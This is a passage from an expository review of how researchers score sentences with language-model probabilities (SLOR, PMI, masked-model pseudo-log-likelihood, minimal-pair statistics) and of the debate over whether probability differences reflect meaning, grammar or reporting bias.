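Researchers also apply SLOR to part of a text. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) scores a construction given the words before it, and *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) scores a follow-up sentence given a "let alone" sentence. For its tests of grammatical form, the second study makes the same change to a sentence with "let alone" and to one with "and", then checks whether SLOR falls more for "let alone". This comparison cancels out any effect the change has on both sentences.

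SLOR assumes that word frequency affects every model's scores to the same degree. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested that by fitting the size of the correction to human ratings:

score(s) = (log P(s) − β log U(s) + γ) / n

SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal, in pairs matched for plausibility, and the models came from two families and had up to 30 billion parameters. In every model the best β was below 1 and the best γ was above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because, according to Tjuatja and colleagues, they are better at predicting rare words from context. The fitted score's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than the plain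 log probability's.

In the rare-word example, the sensible sentence scores higher only if β is above one third. If a researcher uses SLOR's value of 1 without justifying it, the model may be marked correct only because of that choice. The fitted values can't simply be used instead, because they come from ratings of how acceptable sentences sound, and ratings of how plausible events are might give a different β.

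### Several ways to say the same thing

A language model assigns probability to exact strings of words, so a good answer can lose because the model spreads its probability over other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a multiple-choice question about someone who wants to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but "bathtub", which isn't an option, takes much of the probability that might have gone to "whirlpool bath". Likewise, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as North America's most populous nation, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

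Their remedy is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which subtracts the target's log probability in a neutral context:

PMI(T, C) = log P(T | C) − log P(T | neutral context)

After "The bar closed because", the choices are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The neutral context is just the word "because". With invented numbers:

| Target | Given the full context | Given only "because" | PMI |
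|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | **−14** | −15 | 1 |
| it was 3 AM | −16 | −21 | **5** |

"It was crowded" is more probable than "it was 3 AM" after either context. The information that a bar closed barely changes the probability of "it was crowded", but it makes "it was 3 AM" about 150 times as probable.

On multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the size of the model. It did badly on HellaSwag, where the largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2% with the mean and 53.5% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the test's focus on whether each ending is coherent in itself. The wrong endings are often strange enough to be improbable in any context, and PMI subtracts that improbability from the score. For the same reason, PMI is a poor choice for isolated sentences like the laptop pair, where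 the researcher wants to measure how improbable the sentence itself is.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines competition as the total probability of all synonyms of the listed answers. Competition can change the model's choice only if the probability left outside the list is at least as large as the gap between the top two answers. If a model gives "puddle" 0.55 and "whirlpool bath" 0.30, only 0.15 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to "bathtub" and was added to "whirlpool bath", "puddle" would still score higher, so competition would not have caused the mistake.

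The splitting of probability among synonyms affects minimal pairs less than multiple-choice tests. If the two sentences contain the same nouns and verb, synonyms should affect both scores similarly. The effects are less likely to cancel out when the sentences differ in a noun, because "award" shares its probability with "prize", while "battle" may not have such a close synonym.

Scoring one target under two contexts removes the problem. Write T for the target, C₁ and C₂ for the contexts and N for the neutral context:

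PMI(T, C₁) − PMI(T, C₂)
= [log P(T | C₁) − log P(T | N)] − [log P(T | C₂) − log P(T | N)]
= log P(T | C₁) − log P(T | C₂)

The neutral term appears twice and cancels, which removes everything about the target that doesn't depend on the context, including how rare its words are and how many synonyms they have. If "The girl had a little beak" scores −18 after the canary costume and −22 after the cute child, its score is 4 higher after the costume, whether the sentence scores −25 or −40 in a neutral context.

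Holtzman and colleagues confirmed this by reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that they compared one ending after two beginnings rather than two endings after one beginning. For example, they compared "It was crowded so the bar closed" with "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". The sum, the mean and PMI then gave identical accuracy in every model. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered GPT-3's log probability for the answer from about −16 to −20. After the reversal, the log probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

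### Models that fill in hidden words

Some models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn by filling in hidden ("masked") words, using the text on both sides. The chain rule doesn't apply to their predictions. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The researcher hides one token, records the log probability of the right answer, puts the token back and moves on to the next:

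PLL(s) = sum over all tokens of log P(token | all the other tokens in s)

The result isn't the log probability of the sentence, and it gives far too much credit to words that span several tokens. To predict "so" when "uven" and "ir" are visible, the model hardly needs the rest of the sentence. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, who use "souvenir" as their example, correct this by also hiding the later tokens of the same word:

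corrected PLL(s) = sum over all tokens of log P(token | s without that token and the later tokens of its word)

The model now has to predict "so" from the other words in the sentence, then "uven" from those words and "so", much as a left-to-right model would within the word. Kauf and Ivanova tried the original and corrected versions on the swapped-role sentences. With the original version, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores, when they should get lower ones. The correction reversed this tendency and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding the whole word each time, but this lowered the scores of long words too much.

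On BLiMP, the standard grammar benchmark, the correction raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Hiding the whole word instead gave accuracies 1.3 to 2.4 points lower than the correction did. These differences are small, but papers sometimes rank models on differences of that size.

### From scores to a claim

Most studies reduce the scores to pair accuracy, which counts a correct ranking by 0.01 the same as one by 10. A difference of 0.01 means that the sentences are almost equally probable, while a difference of 10 means that one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The average difference keeps this information, but a few extreme pairs can dominate it. If a model ranks nine pairs wrongly by 0.5 each and one correctly by 10, its average difference is +0.55, but its accuracy is 10%. Reporting both figures lets readers spot such cases.

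The size of the difference in log probability between the sentences in a pair can be informative. In tests of grammar, Hu and colleagues found that these differences correlate with the differences in people's acceptability ratings. Sizes are harder to compare between models, since one model may generally give more extreme probabilities than another.

To check whether an accuracy is better than guessing, researchers commonly use a binomial test, as Kauf and colleagues did. It gives the probability of getting at least that many pairs right if each were a coin toss. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an accuracy, is:

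standard error = √(p(1 − p) / number of pairs)

Here p is the true accuracy. For a model that guesses, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points on the 154 English pairs in the study of possible, typical and related endings, and 6.6 points on the 57 Mandarin pairs. To differ from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, a model must get at least 90 of the English pairs (58%) or 37 of the Mandarin pairs (65%) right. An accuracy of 60% is therefore evidence that a model does better than guessing on the English pairs, but it could easily be luck on the Mandarin pairs. The standard error shrinks at higher accuracies, to 1.8 and 2.9 points for a true accuracy of 95%.

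Passing the test shows little more than that the model isn't guessing at random. A model that simply gives higher probabilities to sentences about people would pass easily on swaps between people and things. It is often better to compare the model's accuracy with that of a simpler system on the same pairs, or with its own accuracy when the context is removed.

When two models take the same test, comparing their standard errors ignores which pairs each model ranked correctly. Suppose one ranks 123 of 154 pairs correctly and the other 131. If we treat the results as separate samples, the gap of 5 points is hardly larger than its standard error of 4.3. But if the second model got every pair right that the first did, plus eight more, then the models disagree on only those eight pairs, and the second is right on all of them. If the models were equally good, a split this one-sided would happen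 less than 1% of the time.

These calculations also assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template usually aren't. In the world-knowledge set, for example, each of the 880 templates yields five items. If a model succeeds or fails on a whole template at once, the set effectively contains 880 observations, and the standard error near chance is 1.7 points instead of 0.8.

A similar oversight can make the chance baseline wrong. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* counts an item as correct only if the well-formed sentence outscores four corrupted versions, and puts chance at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power. But all four comparisons involve the same well-formed sentence, so they aren't independent. If a model scored all five sentences at random, the well-formed one would come first a fifth of the time, so 20% is the fairer baseline.

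Mixed-effects models, a kind of regression, use the scores themselves and deal with several of these issues together. A simplified version of the one that Kauf and colleagues fitted looks like this:

score = a + b × plausibility + c × word frequency + d × length + uᵢ + vᵢ × plausibility + error

The main quantity of interest is b, the average effect of plausibility after adjusting for frequency and length. The term uᵢ gives each item i its own baseline, since some items describe unusual things in both versions. The term vᵢ lets the effect of plausibility vary between items, so that a few items with large effects aren't mistaken for a general pattern. Kauf and colleagues also included item type, voice (active or passive), and separate frequencies for the doer, the verb and the thing acted on. Their regression had no term for how closely the words are related in topic, so part of b could reflect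 relatedness rather than plausibility.

### Practice in 2026

Careful studies now combine these tools. For example, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (November 2026) use SLOR to score each sentence in *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian grammar benchmark, and for a BERT-style model they replace the log probability with the corrected PLL. SLOR requires token frequencies, which they count in the training data for the models they trained themselves. For the four models that others trained, they estimate the frequencies from Wikipedia and a sample of web text, so those corrections are partly guesswork.

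To estimate the margin of error, they draw 10,000 random samples of the pairs, with replacement, and recompute the accuracy each time (a method called bootstrapping). They trained each of their own models five times from different random starting points. The samples vary the training run as well as the pairs, so the interval also reflects how much a model's accuracy changes from one run to another. The best model scored 92% on the 508 hand-written items, with a 95% interval from 90.4% to 94.1%.

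Popa and colleagues also report how often a model chose the same sentence as an individual participant. The best model did so 89.8% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 93.1% of the time. This measure would suit tests of plausibility well, because it doesn't assume one right answer for a pair that divides people. Their choice of SLOR is harder to justify for such tests, because the earlier work they cite found that it predicted people's ratings of acceptability, not plausibility, better than other scores did.

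Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes replacing the pair with a scale. The text given to the model describes a task and a rating scale, say from 1 to 5, and stops just before the number. The researcher then computes the surprisal of each number. The one with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the entropy of the five probabilities measures its uncertainty:

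H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

Suppose one sentence gets the probabilities 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.80 for the ratings 1 to 5, and another gets 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The most probable rating is 5 for both, but the entropy is 0.66 for the first and 1.57 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.61. A pair comparison has no direct counterpart to this entropy. Katz tried the method on tasks such as spotting causal claims and figurative language. The lowest surprisal tended to fall near the expected rating, and ambiguous items tended to have higher entropy.

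The drawback is that the model has to follow a description of a rating task, which makes the method similar to prompting. The numbers also bring back problems that pairs avoid, since "5" may be more common than "2" in any text, and the model's probability for that rating is split between "5" and "five". A series of sentences that get steadily stranger, like the four versions of the cake-baking item, gives a graded result without any instructions. People would first have to agree on the order of the sentences, but a model that guesses would put all four in that order only once in 24 tries, so each item provides stronger evidence than a pair does.

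## The case that probability differences are evidence about meaning

Nobody tells a base model which events are plausible, so if it still assigns a higher probability to the sensible sentence in nearly every pair, that pattern needs an explanation. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues argue that prediction rewards knowledge of events. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues offer a mathematical theory of sentence probability that was meant for grammar but also helps clarify what a difference between two sentences' scores measures.

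### Why prediction should require knowledge of events

People mostly write about things that happen, have happened or will happen, so text is an indirect record of events. A system that predicts text well has probably picked up some of the regularities in those events. Kauf and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy". People wash both hair and cars, but the shampoo makes "hair" a much better guess than "car". Reading experiments show that people use this kind of knowledge to anticipate words, and Kauf and colleagues suggest that a model could do the same.

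A model could also learn something about which events are likely from which words occur together. In their later study of log probabilities, Kauf and colleagues point out that "actor" appears more often with "award" than with "battle", and a model might learn from this that actors are more likely to win awards. But a model can't rely only on combinations it has already seen, because 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs can form 100 billion sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop", and nobody has written most of them. To predict well, it has to generalize from the events described in its training text to new ones.

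If prediction teaches event knowledge, models should give plausible sentences higher probabilities than implausible ones. If it doesn't, their preferences should not systematically match plausibility, so the hypothesis can be tested. Kauf and colleagues define event knowledge as a systematic preference for plausible sentences. This definition is behavioural, so a model can meet it however it works internally.

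### Messages and errors

The theory in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* starts with a speaker who has a message in mind, written m. The speaker either expresses it according to the rules of the language (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string of words s as a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

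The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which indicates whether the speaker expresses m correctly or makes an error. P(m) is the probability that a speaker wants to express m, P(g | m) is the probability of g given that message, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is s.

To keep the analysis manageable, the theory assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that each grammatical sentence expresses exactly one message. In real language, different sentences can describe the same event, as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" do. Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message, so these sentences express two different messages. A message in this theory is therefore more specific than a meaning, and P(m) depends partly on which wording people prefer.

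They also assume that errors are rare, with a small probability ε roughly the same for every message. This isn't quite true either, because a message that requires several nested clauses is easier to get wrong. But error rates only need to vary much less than message probabilities do. Finally, errors tend to produce something close to the intended sentence. If a speaker could make K different errors at each step, the probability of producing a particular string d errors away is about (ε/K)ᵈ.

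Their example is a miniature language of eight strings, formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the strings are grammatical. "The moon emerges" means that the only moon emerges, "A moon emerges" means that at least one does, and "The moons emerge" means that at least two do. On Earth, people talk about a single moon far more often than about several.

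Suppose that speakers make an error 0.3% of the time and that three different errors are possible, so each particular error has a probability of 0.1%. With invented message frequencies, a large collection of text might contain:

| String | Grammatical | How it mostly arises | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | as intended | 5,000 |
| A moon emerges | yes | as intended | 500 |
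| The moon emerge | no | error for "The moon emerges" | 5 |
| The moons emerge | yes | as intended | 1 |

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is five times as common as the grammatical "The moons emerge". Although errors are rare, the message this one is meant to express is much more common. GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" the higher probability of the two, and it generally gives higher probabilities to the strings with a singular "moon". A fairer test of agreement would compare "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges", since the two have the same likely message.

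Hu and colleagues apply their definition of a minimal pair a little inconsistently. It requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely attempt to express the grammatical string's message, but they count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs in the example because the strings differ by one edit.

### What the difference measures

For a grammatical sentence s with message m, the sum splits into two parts:

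P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m) + (contributions from errors in expressing other messages)

The (1 − ε) × P(m) part covers speakers who meant m and expressed it correctly, which always produces s. The rest covers speakers who meant something else and produced s by mistake. Hu and colleagues assume that no nearby message is so much more probable than m that these mistakes matter, so they drop the second part:

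log P(s) ≈ log P(m) + log(1 − ε) ≈ log P(m)

If ε is 0.003, log(1 − ε) is about −0.003, which is negligible when sentences differ by several units.

For an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from s, the result is:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

The constant depends on how many errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one score from the other removes log P(m) and leaves the drop in log probability caused by the error, which is what a test of grammar should measure.

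A test of meaning keeps both sentences grammatical and changes the message. Applying the approximation to each sentence gives:

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The difference between the scores is then roughly the difference between the log probabilities of the two messages. Hu and colleagues don't draw this inference from the theory themselves, because they are concerned with grammaticality and mostly treat differences in message as something to control for. They come close to drawing it when they explain why "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store". They also use log P(m) to represent the plausibility of the message in their account of how people rate sentences.

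In the invented example at the start, the log probabilities of the laptop pair differed by 5.3. On this reading, speakers are about 200 times as likely to want to say that the teacher bought the laptop as that the laptop bought the teacher. This inference holds only if the model's probabilities are close to those of real text, because the theory describes how people produce sentences. Hu and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for moderately sized models trained on internet-scale text.

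The assumption about errors is less safe in tests of meaning. People rarely want to say that a laptop bought a teacher, but someone who means that a teacher bought a laptop might swap the nouns by mistake. Suppose the strange message is a millionth as probable as the ordinary one, and speakers swap the nouns once in 10,000 times. About 99% of the occurrences of "The laptop bought the teacher" would then be slips. The log probabilities of the sentences would differ by 9.2, while those of the messages differ by 13.8. The sensible sentence still gets the higher score, so pair accuracy is unaffected, but the difference between the scores understates how improbable the strange message is.

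*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a listener who infers which intended message most likely produced the words, taking into account how likely the speaker was to mean each message. This prior probability, P(m), depends on who is speaking. For example, an astronomer who studies Jupiter is more likely than most people to mention several moons. A language model learns from many writers, so without any context its P(m) reflects the whole mixture, and training on a different collection of text would give different values.

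### Likely to be said, plausible and true

If this reading is right, a sentence's score measures how likely people are to express its message. This likelihood is related to plausibility because people more often have reason to describe things that happen. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that computational models of plausibility rely on this relationship, and that the frequency of language does correlate with its plausibility.

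How likely an event is can differ from how often people describe it. Teachers blink far more often than they resign, yet "The teacher resigned" is probably the more common sentence. A wolf swallowing a grandmother is very implausible, but it is familiar from a fairy tale. Truth is different from both, since many people say that bats are blind, which is false.

For reports of real events, P(m) is roughly the probability of the event multiplied by the probability that somebody mentions it. Suppose one event is 100 times as common as another, but people are 1,000 times as likely to mention the rarer one when it happens. The rarer event then appears in text ten times as often, and the log probability of its sentence is about 2.3 higher. If the researcher labeled the more common event's sentence as correct, a model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly would be marked wrong on this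 pair.

There are good reasons to expect cases like this. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models speakers as choosing their words to suit the context and leaving out what the context already makes clear. Kauf and colleagues discuss the resulting reporting bias, in which people leave out common knowledge and write at length about unusual events. They suggest that this bias may be why models have more trouble with unlikely events than with impossible ones. Unlikely events are overrepresented in text relative to how often they happen, while impossible events hardly appear at all. The score should therefore be a better guide to plausibility when one of the events is impossible.

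The bias affects people too. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say. But blind people learn many other visual concepts, which suggests that descriptions can teach a lot about the world even though they sample it unevenly.

A language model shouldn't match plausibility perfectly, because people also use language to speculate and tell stories. Even a sentence about a laptop buying a teacher can make sense with enough backstory. Kauf and colleagues argue that a model restricted to plausible events would be a worse model of language.

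Formatting also affects the comparison. Pasternak suggests that models seldom use capitals or italics for emphasis without being prompted, which lowers the probability of both sentences in a stress pair and makes them harder to compare. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell, but every model still scored above chance. The models had evidently learned something about emphasis that didn't depend on familiar formatting, and log probabilities reflected this less clearly when the text was unlike what a model would normally write.

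### What people leave unsaid

People tend to leave out the obvious, which makes probability a poorer measure of plausibility but can also reveal what sentences imply. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves this second point for idealised speakers who weigh the information a sentence adds against the effort of saying it. After "The teacher bought a red laptop", the sentence "The teacher bought a laptop" adds nothing, because the first sentence entails it, so such a speaker has as little reason to say it as to repeat a sentence word for word.

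Write p(x y) for the probability that a text consists of sentence x followed by sentence y, and p(x, end) for the probability that it stops after x. If x entails y, then:

p(x y) / p(x, end) = p(y y) / p(y, end)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping there, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after it. In both cases y adds no information, so only the effort of saying it matters, and the ratios are equal. Someone who knew the exact probabilities could test for entailment this way without knowing anything else about what the sentences mean. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) concludes that next-word prediction could in principle teach all of semantics, if semantics requires only the ability to judge entailment.

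The proof extends the case beyond plausibility, but it is far from a practical test. Real people repeat themselves for emphasis or to make sure they have been understood. The formula also requires the probability of a text that says the same thing twice in a row. Such texts are rare, so a real model may estimate their probabilities poorly.

### Tests of the theory

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on about 280,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in English and Chinese. The theory predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, since both come from the same message. If probability depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical sentences would instead get about the same near-zero probability. The paired probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages, for small models as well as larger ones.

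The theory also predicts a weaker correlation when the sentences in a pair are less alike in meaning. Hu and colleagues estimated this similarity from sentence embeddings and used it to sort the pairs into ten equal groups. The correlation was generally weaker in groups with less similar sentences.

Shared words could also produce these correlations, which weakens their support for the theory. In the swapped-role sentences of Kauf and colleagues, the two versions have very different messages, but their scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence. For the person-and-thing sentences, people's plausibility ratings of the two versions correlated at −0.29. The theory can explain the correlation in scores, since messages about teachers and laptops may all be more common than messages about milliners and fedoras, but a simpler explanation is that common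 words raise the scores of both sentences.

Comparing the models with people is a more demanding test. If both sentences in a pair express the same message, the difference between their log probabilities should reflect how bad the error is, and so should the difference between people's acceptability ratings. Hu and colleagues used existing ratings for 1,883 English pairs from a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. They first removed the pairs whose wording differed most, such as one that paired a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". In both languages, pairs with larger differences in log probability tended to have larger differences in human ratings.

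This agreement should also weaken as the messages diverge. It did in English, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese embeddings may have been poorer, that the pairs covered a narrower range of similarity, or that Chinese ratings reflect somewhat different factors. The sample was also very small. Even before any pairs were removed, ten groups would have had about 21 pairs each. A correlation calculated from so few pairs can easily be off by 0.2, so the Chinese result is weak evidence either way.

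None of these tests compares two grammatical sentences with different messages, so they support the inference about meaning only indirectly. Studies of models' internal states give more direct support. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found that 25 base models represent grammaticality in a way that other properties of the sentences can't fully explain. That fits the idea that grammaticality is only one of the things that determine a sentence's probability.

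Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six base models, using ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, the classifier picked out the grammatical sentence more accurately than log probability did in all six models. On pairs from Kauf and colleagues, where both sentences are grammatical and differ only in plausibility, log probability did substantially better than the classifier. One would expect these results if a sentence's probability reflects its message as well as its grammar, and the classifier had learned to detect mainly the grammar.

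## The case that they show something less than meaning

Critics can remain unconvinced even when a model gives the sensible sentence the higher probability in nearly every pair. Some think so many things affect a sentence's probability that a difference between two scores is a poor sign of a difference in meaning. Better pairs might satisfy these critics. Others hold on principle that a system trained on text alone has no grasp of meaning, so no score could persuade them.

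### Words that go together

People who write about cures also write about doctors, so a model trained to predict text learns to expect "doctor" after "cure" and "disease". It can learn this without learning who discovered what. In most pairs, the sensible sentence is also the one whose words more often appear together, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned anything about events.

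If a model relies on association, it should make specific mistakes. In another pair from Michaelov and colleagues, a car gets a parking ticket from either "the explorer" or "the brake", and such a model should assign a higher probability to "the brake".

Swapping the roles weakens the objection, because "teacher", "bought" and "laptop" are equally related in either order. A critic can answer that the model has learned associations that depend on order, such as that "teacher" tends to come before "bought" and "laptop" after it. That may well be true, but a model that has learned which nouns come before and after thousands of verbs, and extends this to combinations it has never seen, has learned a good deal about who does what to whom. If "association" covers every regularity in text, no experiment could count against the objection, and calling the model's knowledge "association" no longer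 identifies anything the model lacks.

The objection is more useful when association means only that words belong to the same topic, because pairs like the one with the brake can then test it. If a model still prefers the sensible sentence, the problem was only with the easier pairs. If it switches to the sentence with the related word, the problem is with the model, at least for sentences of that kind.

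### What people choose to write about

Reporting bias also makes text a distorted record of the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how large the distortion can be by comparing US transport statistics for 2006 with the number of times each kind of crash came up in about a trillion words of web text:

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in text |
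|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The text also covers years and countries that the crash figures don't, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Everyday actions show the same pattern. "Murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

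Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as their listeners need and no more. People rarely say "the man with two legs", because listeners already assume it. People also prefer to talk about what interests them more, such as a murder rather than a hug.

Reporting bias is the biggest problem for pairs in which both events are possible but the unlikely one is more worth mentioning. Yellow pencils are ordinary in the United States, so a writer has more reason to mention a pencil's colour when it is blue. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed in large collections of text that writers are less likely to give a colour for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Swapping the roles in a sentence doesn't remove the problem, because the unlikely version can be more newsworthy, as in the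 old newspaper saying about "man bites dog".

Kauf and colleagues point out that pairs with an impossible event are safer, but this doesn't hold when people like to talk about the impossible event. Gordon and Van Durme describe a program that extracts general claims from text, and it extracted the claim that pigs may fly from the idiom "when pigs fly". In a large collection of texts, it also found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. If a model's probabilities matched those counts, the log probabilities of the two claims would differ by only about 1.

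The best reply is that text also conveys ordinary facts indirectly. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" is only worth saying because most trees have them. A model that predicts such sentences well may have to learn the norms behind them.

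Earlier studies found that smaller models such as GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models trained only on text can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

This reply defends the model's knowledge better than it defends sentence probability as a measure of that knowledge. A question about typical colours asks for the norm directly, whereas the probability of a sentence also depends on how likely people are to write it. A model could know that most pencils are yellow and still predict, correctly, that writers mention blue ones, so its "wrong" answer on that pair would be weak evidence about what it knows. But reporting bias can't explain success on the same pairs, since a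 model that prefers the ordinary event does so despite the bias.

### No threshold for single sentences

People can see that something is wrong with "The laptop bought the teacher" without a comparison sentence, but the log probability a model assigns to it means little until a researcher compares it with another sentence's. Critics take this as a sign that the method measures something other than human judgment. They made this argument about grammar, but it also applies to meaning.

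The dispute grew out of *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), which reported perfect or nearly perfect pair accuracy for two versions of GPT-3 on all but one construction. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, on which people also scored below chance. The size of the surprisal difference predicted how many people would accept a sentence.

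Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther replied in 2024 that this held models and people to different standards, because the people had judged sentences one at a time. If a model needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad, they wrote in a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, "this already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They also argued that if probability reflected grammar, sentences above some threshold should be mostly grammatical and those below it mostly ungrammatical. The best threshold they found for each of 13 models sorted only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

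Hu and colleagues expected this overlap. Their theory implies that an ungrammatical sentence with a common message can outscore a grammatical one with a rare message. These invented log probabilities show what that does to a threshold:

| Subject | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common | He is at home. (−20) | He are at home. (−25) |
| Rare | Cordelia is at home. (−35) | Cordelia are at home. (−40) |

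The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 100%. But "He are at home" scores higher than "Cordelia is at home", so any threshold misclassifies at least one of the four sentences.

To measure how well scores separate unpaired sentences, Hu and colleagues used the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows what happens as the threshold moves: it plots the share of grammatical sentences that the threshold accepts against the share of ungrammatical ones that it wrongly accepts. The area under it equals the share of all possible match-ups that the grammatical sentence wins, with ties counting half:

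AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of grammatical sentences × number of ungrammatical sentences)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. In the example, the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. That is also the highest AUC Hu and colleagues found in real data, where pair accuracy was about 80%. The theory also predicts that correcting for length or word frequency should help a little, by making the scores depend less on the message. These corrections did help, and mean log probability and SLOR separated the sentences best.

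The overlap confirms that a raw score can't show whether a single sentence is grammatical, which a person can judge, but it doesn't show that the model is ignorant of grammar. Hu and colleagues answer the charge of unfairness by arguing that a good test has to suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That argument justifies using pairs to find out what a model has learned, but it would be a weak defence of the claim that models judge sentences the way people do.

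The missing threshold may be due more to the measure than to the model. Wang and colleagues also tested their grammar classifier, which reads a model's internal states, on unpaired sentences. They trained it only on English, but for the largest model it reached an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish, compared with 0.66 for log probability. In Russian, the figures were 0.65 and 0.47. The model evidently had information about the grammar of single sentences that its probabilities obscured.

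People's ratings can similarly hide distinctions that people are able to make. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues found that people rated the likelihood of impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and inconceivable ones, such as baking it inside a sigh, as equally close to zero, but could tell the two categories apart when asked to sort the events.

### When nonsense scores worse than bad grammar

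Another test of the measure compares different kinds of fault. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) made four variants of each of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". They expected the ungrammatical variants to raise surprisal the most. They tested eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned.

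| Ending | Type | Expected rise in surprisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | normal but less frequent | smallest | smallest in all eight models |
| cold tears | odd, but possible to drink | small | similar to "water cold" in seven models, larger in one |
| cold laptops | impossible to drink | medium | larger than "water cold" in all eight models |
| water cold | ungrammatical | largest | smaller than "cold laptops" in all eight models |

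Leivada and colleagues conclude that low probability isn't a sign of bad grammar specifically. They compare treating it as one to judging whether a dish has too much salt from the diner's look of disgust. If only the salt varies, the look is a perfect guide, but too much oregano could produce the same look.

The conclusion is right, but it doesn't contradict the theory of Hu and colleagues. "Water cold" is a small slip in expressing a very common message, while almost nobody wants to say that John was craving a glass of laptops. If that message is rarer than the slip, the grammatical sentence should get the lower probability.

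The ungrammatical sentences were also a weak test. "A glass of water cold enough to hurt his teeth" is grammatical English, so when a model processes the sentence from left to right, nothing clearly signals an error until the full stop. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of grammatical error, and that the word order in "water cold" is normal in languages such as Spanish, which were probably also in the models' training data.

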